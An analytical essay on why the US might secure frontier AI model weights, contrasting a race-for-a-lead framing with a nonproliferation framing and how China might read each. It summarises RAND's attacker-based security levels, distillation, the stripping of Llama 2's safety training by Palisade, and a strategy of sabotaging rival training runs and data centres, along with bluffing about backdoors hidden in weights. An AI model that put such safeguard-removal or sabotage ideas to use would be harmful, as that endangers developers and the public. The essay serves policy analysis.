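# Securing AI model weights: to keep a national lead or to prevent proliferation, and how Beijing reads each purpose

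## What are model weights, and why does the reason given for guarding them matter?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they encode nearly all of its abilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months and large sums producing them. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Weight security means measures that stop people from copying weights without permission. Americans who argue for more of it give two main reasons: to keep the United States ahead of China, and to keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or computer attacks, away from terrorists and criminals.

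Both reasons support better security for model weights, and a single author often gives both. One is to keep China behind, and the other is to keep the weights from terrorists and criminals, which China might well want too. Chinese officials hear these arguments as well as American officials do, so the reason given could affect how China responds to the security measures. Whether it does is a hard empirical question.

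### What a thief gets, and what he still lacks

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by a long series of very large tables, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the entries in those tables. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that gave the subject most of its vocabulary, focused on weights because they combine the results of the costly parts of development: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. The report cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. The prices are two years old, but they show why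 a copy is worth stealing, since a thief avoids the cost of training, which is nearly all of the expense.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can do none of this to someone who runs his own copy. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because whoever holds the weights can train it again. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, reported that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not very capable even then, so the experiment is little evidence of how much harm a thief could do, but it does show that safety training is no substitute for securing the weights.

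Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A small group with one narrow purpose may need only a few, while a state that wants to use the model across its economy and armed forces needs data centres full of them. The American telecommunications agency NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether a legal demand to take a model down can work. The thief also needs the architecture, the design that the weights fit into, though RAND thought he might infer it from the structure of the weights.

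A thief who copies the weights does not get the staff who built the model, or the next version, and gets only part of the staff's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Weights reveal some of these, but most are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The insights matter a good deal. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a rival who steals no weights can match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing power. A stolen copy therefore falls behind newer models, which should trouble a state trying to keep pace more than it troubles a criminal who wants one particular ability and can use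 it for years.

### Theft, distillation and open release

As far as outsiders know, weights have rarely been stolen from leading developers. By 2024, RAND knew of one leak, or two by a looser count, that had permanently put a then-leading model beyond its developer's control. But models' abilities also spread without break-ins.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of somebody else's. This copies the other model's abilities, usually imperfectly, without taking its weights. RAND lists distillation among 38 methods of attack, but securing the weights doesn't prevent it, because the company sells the outputs. The defences are to limit how many queries one customer may send and to watch for queries that look like harvesting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a model's outputs among the assets that need protection,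 alongside the weights and the research behind them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so guarding any particular copy has no value, as RAND observed. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warned that the five-month gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in cyber ability.

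These other routes limit what weight security can achieve for either purpose. If the aim is to keep China behind, distillation and the work of Chinese laboratories may produce a similar model within months, however well the weights are guarded. If the aim is to keep an ability from terrorists, guarding the weights works only until some developer, American or Chinese, publishes a model with the same ability. In either case weight security mostly provides a delay, which can be very valuable but is less than advocates sometimes claim.

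### Five levels of security

RAND's report matched five levels of security to five classes of attacker, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The levels are cumulative, and a system at a given level should probably withstand attackers of the matching class or any lower one.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what the level requires |
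|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
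| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, stronger isolation |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Operations in the top class are far more capable than the rest. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as comparable to a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to a billion dollars and with access that a state has built up over decades. In 2024 RAND considered security against such an operation "currently not possible" and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

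RAND offered its levels as rough benchmarks, not as a standard for compliance. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. RAND's levels are based on who is trying to break in, whereas Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" set safeguards according to what a model can do.

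The public evidence on how secure the companies are consists mostly of informed guesses. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some well below that. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) judged them "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to capable states. Neither assessment is an audit. The 2026 essay pointed to recent lapses at Anthropic, including a reported breach in April in which unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. That was improper use of a model, and the essay does not describe anyone stealing the weights.

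In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May the company doubted that isolated networks, the central part of SL5, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, but it had put little of the effort into matching physical security. Thiergart's task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. So for now the companies probably have a fair defence against criminals but a weak one against a determined state, and work to close that gap is at an early stage.

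### Two ways to justify the same lock

The lead-preservation framing justifies weight security as a way to keep one country's AI ahead of a rival's, such as China's. Its best-known source is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The nonproliferation framing justifies weight security as a way to keep dangerous AI from actors no state wants to have it, chiefly non-state actors such as terrorist organisations and criminal gangs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy to describe this aim.

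Keeping a national lead and preventing proliferation are different arguments for guarding weights, but they often appear together, and the same person or security measure can be associated with both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make both in one sentence, warning that leaked insights "could erode technological leads and, in some cases, lower barriers to dangerous AI capabilities". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the protection of weights as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse, which is close to a pure nonproliferation argument. But the company's roadmap calls for safety policy that avoids "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". A Chinese analyst looking for the company's real purpose could find support for either one.

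Someone can name China as the likely thief without arguing for an American lead. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. People can want such a strategy for reasons that have little to do with a race. The Palisade director worried that a government willing to steal a model under pressure would be unlikely to handle it carefully. An argument is about preserving a lead if it would still hold against a careful and responsible rival, as it would if the complaint were simply that the rival would catch up.

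### Why a lock can alarm a rival

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named an old problem the "security dilemma". A state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off although neither meant any harm. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem eases when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A lock ought to be easy to recognise as defensive, because it threatens nobody and takes away nothing that a rival owns.

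Like weight security, missile defences harm no one directly, but they caused alarm during the Cold War because a country behind a good shield might feel free to strike first. Weight security could have a similar effect if the protected model promised a decisive advantage. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is to protect a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where each model helps to build the next. They expect rival states to have strong incentives to acquire such models or to prevent others from having them. Once the models are secured, a government that fears falling far behind loses a chance to catch up by theft, and perhaps some of its ability to tell how far ahead its rival is.

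At this point the stated purpose may begin to matter. If Americans say they are guarding the weights to stay ahead, Chinese officials have some reason to ask what the lead is for, and to prepare for an unpleasant answer by spending more, spying more, or turning to sabotage. (Thiergart, in her 2025 talk, expected incentives for sabotage to rise steeply if the two countries were nearly even as AI took over AI research.) If Americans say they are guarding the weights to stop terrorists, China loses the same access, but the explanation doesn't imply a plan to use a lead against it.

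This is a deduction from theory, and its weakness is that a cautious government might ignore the stated reason altogether and look only at the security measures and the weights they protect. Statements are easy to make, and signalling theory, the study of how rivals convey their intentions, gives reasons to discount them.

Evidence about Chinese reactions could help settle the matter only up to a point. "Beijing" is shorthand for many institutions, including the party leadership, the Foreign Ministry, the ministries that fund and regulate technology, the armed forces and the intelligence services. These institutions have different jobs and may disagree. There are also scholars who may advise officials without speaking for them. A Foreign Ministry statement is good evidence of what the government wants foreigners to hear, and an export rule or a treaty signature is good evidence of what it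 is prepared to do. Outsiders can only infer the leaders' private beliefs from such words and actions, and the inference could be wrong even when the words and actions agree.

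## What is said for securing weights in order to keep a national lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for guarding weights to keep a national lead in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He had left OpenAI, where he worked on controlling AI that is smarter than people. He argues that AGI is near, that whoever has it first will dominate militarily, and that China can catch up by stealing it. If the United States prevents the theft and stays well ahead, he says, it will have time to make the technology safe. These steps depend on one another, so a reader who doubts one has less reason to accept the very expensive security he asks for.

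### AGI soon, and a decisive weapon

The summary of *Situational Awareness* calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner reached that date by extending trends. By his estimate, better methods alone were making training about three times more efficient each year, and companies were also buying far more chips. He expected the resulting models to do the work of AI researchers and improve their successors. This would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid climb to AI much smarter than any human (superintelligence).

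In Lawfare in August 2024, Kannegieter questioned whether AGI was so near, and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. The fund is a reason for some caution about his claims, though he also stood to lose money if he was wrong. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his predictions, found that most of those it examined on technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course. That record supports his trend lines better than it does the sudden climb in AI capability he expected after AGI.

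*The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China in Aschenbrenner's series, uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be militarily decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks it would probably even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, by locating submarines, sending in swarms of tiny drones and mass-producing missile interceptors.

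Much of the argument depends on this premise, which has the least evidence behind it. The coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained with them, while a country with superintelligence would still have to test designs, find materials and build factories. Aschenbrenner admits these obstacles exist but expects robots to overcome most of them within a few years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can deter an attack if a few of its warheads are likely to survive, so the attacker would need near-certainty about weapons that nobody had ever used in war. If the military advantage took fifteen years to arrive, losing the weights would still be serious, but a rival would have time to respond.

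### How China could close the gap

In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was racing. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, so its spies were not yet trying their hardest. Once the party did, he expected China to outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole American grid had. It could also make usable AI chips, which he judged two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He therefore thought China could assemble the computing power, and that everything it still lacked was in American laboratories.

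Weights were one of those ingredients, though Aschenbrenner conceded that the weights of 2024 hardly mattered, since a copy of GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China. He worried that China would later steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Even a country far behind could then use thousands of copies to do AI research and start its own intelligence explosion, and the American lead would vanish. He wanted security work to begin at once because the necessary hardware and data-centre designs would take years.

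In the meantime he was more worried about algorithmic insights, which he calls secrets. He thought these could soon be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power, whereas American export controls raised Chinese costs perhaps threefold. Thousands of people at the laboratories had access to the secrets, although only dozens needed the key details of any one advance. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months without better security. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

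There is better evidence that people try to steal AI technology. In early 2024 American prosecutors charged a Chinese national with taking AI code from Google. According to the indictment, he pasted it into a notes application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner points out that this was enough to get past what was probably the best security in the industry. The case shows that an insider could take valuable files by simple means, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Chinese intelligence could take the weights of a leading model, which are far larger and which fewer employees can copy.

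A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by a private laboratory, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner therefore wants isolated data centres guarded like military bases, researchers working in secure government facilities, intense vetting of staff and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He expects this to slow research, but argues that the country would do better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep its lead than to work at full speed and have the results leak at once. He wants the government to impose the delay on all companies partly because one that accepted it alone might lose customers.

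Aschenbrenner supports the case for secrecy with an example from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist then got the measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. The error helped send the German project towards heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner regards as the mistake that doomed it. But the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it and tested its own bomb in 1949. That precedent suggests a government project with strict security might gain a few years, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner is asking for.

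### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the lead mainly so that an authoritarian government cannot use superintelligence to dominate other countries or make its rule at home permanent. He also wants to use part of the lead for safety. He says a "healthy lead" of about two years would let the United States stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that it could control its systems, or move computing power from improving them to making them safe. He thinks neither country would dare to pause if the lead were only two months. Theft turns a comfortable lead into a close race, so heSees it as a safety problem as well as a military one.

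He doubts that a treaty could do the same job. If a few months' advantage is decisive, each side has a strong incentive to cheat, and a secret crash programme could put that side permanently ahead. He expects an agreement only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted safety rules and a nonproliferation regime.

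If, as the plan assumes, superintelligence gives complete dominance even over a nuclear power, China could not hold the United States to its promise afterwards. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have good reason to act while they still could. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous", and he hopes that the offer of a deal will head off last-ditch sabotage. The plan still depends on China not acting during the months when it has most to fear. It also assumes that an American government with a two-year lead would give up some of it for safety, even though officials could always cite the latest intelligence about China as a reason to continue.

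### Terrorists and rogue states in the same argument

Aschenbrenner mentions terrorists throughout the series. In the essay on security, he says that weights would need protection even without national competition, because a terrorist or a rogue state could steal a model and avoid every safeguard on it. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which the United States works hard to keep from small hostile states even though it would remain far ahead of any that acquired them.

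His most detailed example is North Korea. The American government believes that the country has a national programme to develop biological weapons but only a limited ability to engineer organisms genetically. Aschenbrenner suggests that having only a small group of scientists holds the programme back, and asks what would happen if it had millions of superintelligent ones. He also expects new biological weapons to become cheap enough for terrorist groups.

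*The Project*, the essay in which he predicts that a government AGI effort will be under way by 2027 or 2028, proposes an arrangement modeled on the nuclear settlement. The United States would share the peaceful uses of superintelligence, as it once offered help with civilian nuclear power, and promise not to attack with it. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous applications. He wants the regime, enforced by American power, to restrain Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

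Aschenbrenner gives both common reasons for guarding weights, keeping a national lead and preventing proliferation, but he puts the lead first. In his account, the United States beats China and then sets the rules against proliferation, and China is the most important country that has to accept them. In a purer version of the nonproliferation argument, China could help write the rules. Someone in Beijing who read the whole series would see "nonproliferation" used for an arrangement in which China does not have its own superintelligence.

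### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

Five months after the essays appeared, Congress received a similar idea from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel it had created in 2000 to study relations with China. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, described the commission as well respected in Washington. The commissioners approved their 2024 report unanimously, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

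The first of the 32 recommendations in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence said that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different goals, and a programme might reach one years before the other. Early quotations of the text, including one in the government-technology publication MeriTalk, have "usurp" in place of "surpass", so somebody seems to have corrected the wording after its release.

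The Commission named two steps. The first would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. A company could then plan a power station or a very large data centre without depending on Congress to renew the funds each year. The second would have the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. If a chip factory or transformer maker could not serve everyone, the AGI project would come before commercial customers and most of the armed forces' own purchases.

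None of the 32 recommendations mentions model weights, and the AI part of the chapter behind the proposal, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), does not discuss how to protect them. It covers other ways American technology reaches China. Chinese companies can rent restricted chips through cloud services abroad, and the Commission found no comprehensive American authority to stop them. Investors from China can learn secrets by sitting on the boards of young companies, and a separate recommendation would bar them from those seats, partly to reduce corporate espionage. The chapter also discusses open-weight models. OpenAI cut off China's access to its services in July 2024, but a developer cannot cut off access to a model it has already published. The Commission made no recommendation about open models.

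The Commission's proposal is to fund development, and its link to security comes from the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The Washington Times (2024) described the original as a secret crash project to build the first nuclear bomb. Such a programme would presumably have guarded sites and security-cleared staff, but the Commission asked for neither. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes the link explicit. It sets RAND's view that companies may need government help to prevent theft by states beside the Commission's proposal, which it takes as a sign that the government may want more control over AI.

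The recommendation also leaves out Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting time. It refers to "U.S. AGI leadership" and contains no provision for slowing down if the systems prove hard to control. The concern in the chapter is that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal on the same ground. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI.

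The chapter does not support that last claim. Its section on AI mentions AGI only in the recommendation. It describes China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, more than $150 billion of state investment in semiconductors since 2014, and a campaign to spread AI through industry. It also cites a study of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in eight months of 2020. Of these, 119 seemed to concern AI directly, most often for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and logistics. This shows that the government wants AI for its economy and its armed forces, which is compatible with a secret AGI programme but isn't evidence of one. The chapter also makes technical mistakes. It refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as "a closed model". These mistakes don't refute the recommendation, but they suggest that nobody with technical training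 read the draft closely.

The missing evidence matters because the United States has overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the country built up its forces to close it. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

### The language in 2025 and 2026

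Congress did not create the programme. As of May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of his political prescriptions had gone unfulfilled or that events had moved the other way. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind priority ratings such as DX, for an AGI project. Export controls had loosened. The review treats this finding as provisional because some of his deadlines fall in 2027 or later. The Commission has also turned to other priorities, and its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

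The comparison with the Manhattan Project reappeared in November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order likens the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and says that America is in a race for global technology dominance. Its provisions are more modest than that language. It directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform and train AI models on the government's scientific data to speed up scientific discovery, and it sets security requirements for the platform. It does not merge the private laboratories or take over the protection of their weights, so the models that worry Aschenbrenner most remain under company control.

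Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for keeping a lead in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He contrasted a world in which the United States and China both have very powerful AI with one in which only the United States and its allies have it for a time. He thought they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for the whole industry to slow down, but he still described a Chinese lead as a grave danger.

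The two positions are compatible if a country can use part of its lead to slow down. Companies that are a year ahead can slow down for six months without being overtaken, but companies that are only a month ahead may feel that they can't. Better security would make slowing down less risky, because a rival could not use that time to copy the latest model and overtake. A Chinese reader could fairly object that the slowdown depends on China staying behind while it lasts.

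### Does talk of a race help to start one?

Some critics say that writers like Aschenbrenner helped to create the race they describe. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, an online discussion among people worried about AI risk, one participant blamed that community for helping to bring about the Commission's proposal, saying that many important people had read Aschenbrenner. The timing fits, but the Commission had been writing about technological rivalry with China for years, and nobody in the discussion shows that the commissioners took the idea from him.

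The effect on China is harder to dismiss. Aschenbrenner wrote that China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and he expected advances in AI to change that. Official American proposals to race for AGI could have the same effect. Chinese leaders can see from them that a body advising Congress thinks AGI will tip the balance of power and wants America to have it first. In a position paper sent to the United Nations in December 2021, China had already asked other countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. But Chinese leaders also watch the technology and the money going into it, and they might have reached the same conclusion about AGI on their own.

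In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing fails even on its own assumptions. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but conclude that a race would still be self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose everything may start a war to prevent it, a government in a hurry may lose control of its own system, and the group that controls the winning system may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

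Katzke and Futerman also dispute that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can trust the other's promise to hold back. They think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that neither built it but will race if it expects the other to. Reliable information about the other side can then be enough to prevent the race. Which description is right depends mainly on how likely the winner is to keep control of what it builds. If control is likely, winning is very attractive and Aschenbrenner's fear of cheating is sensible. Both governments have reason to hold back if control is unlikely, because winning would gain them little.

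Even then each government would need to know what the other was doing. Aschenbrenner thinks a secret programme could break any agreement before the other side caught up. That is less plausible if the programme needs enormous data centres with their own power supplies, which are hard to hide, and more plausible if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power required. Strong weight security may make the problem slightly worse, since it also shuts out spies who might have reported that nothing alarming was happening.

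### Naming the thief

Defenders of the lead argument can reply that theft by a state is the most serious threat to the weights, and that planning against it requires naming it. RAND's most demanding security levels exist because of state intelligence services, and China has the skills and the motive. In 2024 Aschenbrenner cited the FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation was larger than those of all other major nations combined. A company that speaks only of criminals will find it hard to justify isolated data centres and intrusive checks on its own staff. Congress is also unlikely to provide help from the intelligence agencies against a threat that officials will not name.

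This is a good argument for being open about the threat of Chinese theft, but it doesn't by itself justify trying to stay ahead of China. A government could leave the aim of keeping China behind out of its speeches without weakening any of its security measures.

Aschenbrenner would answer that the theft and the lead cannot be fully separated, because losing the lead is part of what makes theft dangerous. A stolen model would leave the United States and China racing at full speed, with no time for caution. He could be right, but an official who wanted to protect that time could instead say that theft by any country would make AI more dangerous for all of them. That would give Chinese leaders less reason for alarm than talk of a programme "dedicated to racing".

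## What is said for securing weights in order to stop proliferation?

The nonproliferation argument is instead about keeping weights from terrorists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that all countries have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They want governments to treat dangerous AI somewhat as they treat plutonium, and they oppose any attempt by the United States to be the only country with such AI.

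China should find nonproliferation easier to accept than a race. But the same paper recommends better ways to sabotage rival AI projects, and its "rogue actors" include some states as well as terrorists.

### Why rivals might agree

Hendrycks and colleagues think threats can restrain a great power, which has a lot to lose, but are much less reliable against a terrorist group. States therefore have to limit what such groups can do.

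The paper focuses on biological weapons and attacks on power grids and water systems, on the grounds that attackers are likely to have the advantage in both. A pathogen copies itself, while a cure takes a long time to develop. Power and water companies often run old software for years, either because they can't stop the machinery to update it or because the firm that wrote it has closed. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. The paper therefore argues for restricting a technology only where the harm could be catastrophic and attackers gain more from it than defenders, and for letting technology that mainly helps defenders spread widely.

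Their historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They describe the cult as having limited expertise and suggest that a similar group with AI could do far worse. But Aum had trained scientists and plenty of money, and its attempts at biological weapons still failed. This could mean that know-how was the obstacle, in which case AI might remove some of it, or that even rich and determined groups fail at the practical laboratory work, which a chatbot can't do for them.

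The paper also points out that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms, out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme paid to help Russia contain poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States should likewise urge China to safeguard its AI chips. The same reasoning extends to weights. If the United States only wants to stay ahead, it has little reason to mind when thieves can steal weights from a Chinese laboratory, but if it fears terrorists, it should want that laboratory to be secure.

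### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, using licences, inspections and features that reveal a chip's approximate location. Companies would protect weights and research ideas as governments protect weapon designs. They would also filter their models' outputs and check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

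The comparison with uranium suits chips better than weights. Someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to produce. Weights are closer to the design, since anyone can copy them without limit. The authors accept this, and compare publishing dangerous weights to publishing a "cookbook" for biological weapons, which nobody could withdraw.

The comparison is incomplete even for chips, because chip controls do much less once a model's weights have been stolen. The paper supports these controls with a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That is good reason to think a terrorist group couldn't train a leading model itself. But a group with stolen weights doesn't need to train one, and it might be able to rent the few chips it needs for a narrow purpose. Securing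 the weights therefore matters more than its place as one of three barriers suggests.

The barriers are meant to give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure harder to attack. None of them is expected to be perfect or to hold forever.

### Protection against terrorists, but not against China

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for security that could stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders, but explicitly does not call for security against the most capable states. SL3 is the closest match among RAND's five security levels.

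The reasons are mostly practical. Hendrycks and colleagues think closing every route that a top intelligence service might use could take years of extreme effort. They say that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Expelling these people would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to be ineffective and self-destructive.

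They recommend fairly ordinary measures instead. Staff should use multifactor authentication, lock their screens and close the blinds during internal presentations. Only people who need the weights should have access to them, and the government should help companies vet employees and warn them about hackers' methods. A more unusual suggestion is that a company could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so that a thief who used the weights might expose himself to attack.

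The paper treats theft by a rival superpower as less dangerous than publication. If a developer published a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction, terrorists could download it. The paper therefore calls for an international agreement, drawing on the Biological Weapons Convention, against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Aschenbrenner ranks the dangers in the opposite order, putting China first.

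A quick reader could easily miss how limited the paper's proposal is. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by Hendrycks's own Center for AI Safety, says in its summary that developers must guard weights "like classified intelligence". That phrase suggests clearances for all staff and closed sites, which the paper rejects. A Chinese official who saw only the newsletter could reasonably expect a much more secretive American programme than the paper proposes.

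### Sabotage and competition in the same strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. They picture a huge desert compound that satellites could easily spot and missiles could reach. They argue that China would try to stop the project because it would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and would suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of what they had built. They conclude that severe escalation is the most likely result.

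They call their alternative a "Multipolar Strategy". In a chart comparing policies, they choose to have several "responsible states" hold AI that could serve as a weapon, and reject both a single owner and release to everyone. Their plan would let China stay a major AI power, whereas Aschenbrenner's has it give up superintelligence.

The arrangement depends on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, and in the extreme case bomb a data centre. The hope is that no state will make such a bid because each expects its rivals to sabotage it.

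This kind of deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing, so weight security strong enough to shut out spies could provoke an attack. The authors object to security that could keep out a superpower partly because it risks escalation, so they have a reason besides cost to tolerate some Chinese espionage.

Asking China for help against terrorists is compatible with recommending that states "expand" their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, but it is still awkward. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed missiles at each other for decades while working together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and MAIM would allow China to sabotage an American project just as it would allow the United States to sabotage a Chinese one. The practical difficulty is that inspectors and chip registers that show whether terrorists have chips would also show where China's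 largest data centres are and how many chips they hold. Chinese officials would have to trust that nobody would use the records to choose targets.

The paper's section on competitiveness creates a similar problem. It calls for the Western world to stay at the forefront of AI, and it recommends making chips domestically in case China invades Taiwan. The paper lists export controls on chips twice, once as a way to stop rogue actors and once as a way to secure the West's own supply. A Chinese company that can't buy chips because of these controls can't tell which of the two purposes was the reason.

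### A company's list of thieves

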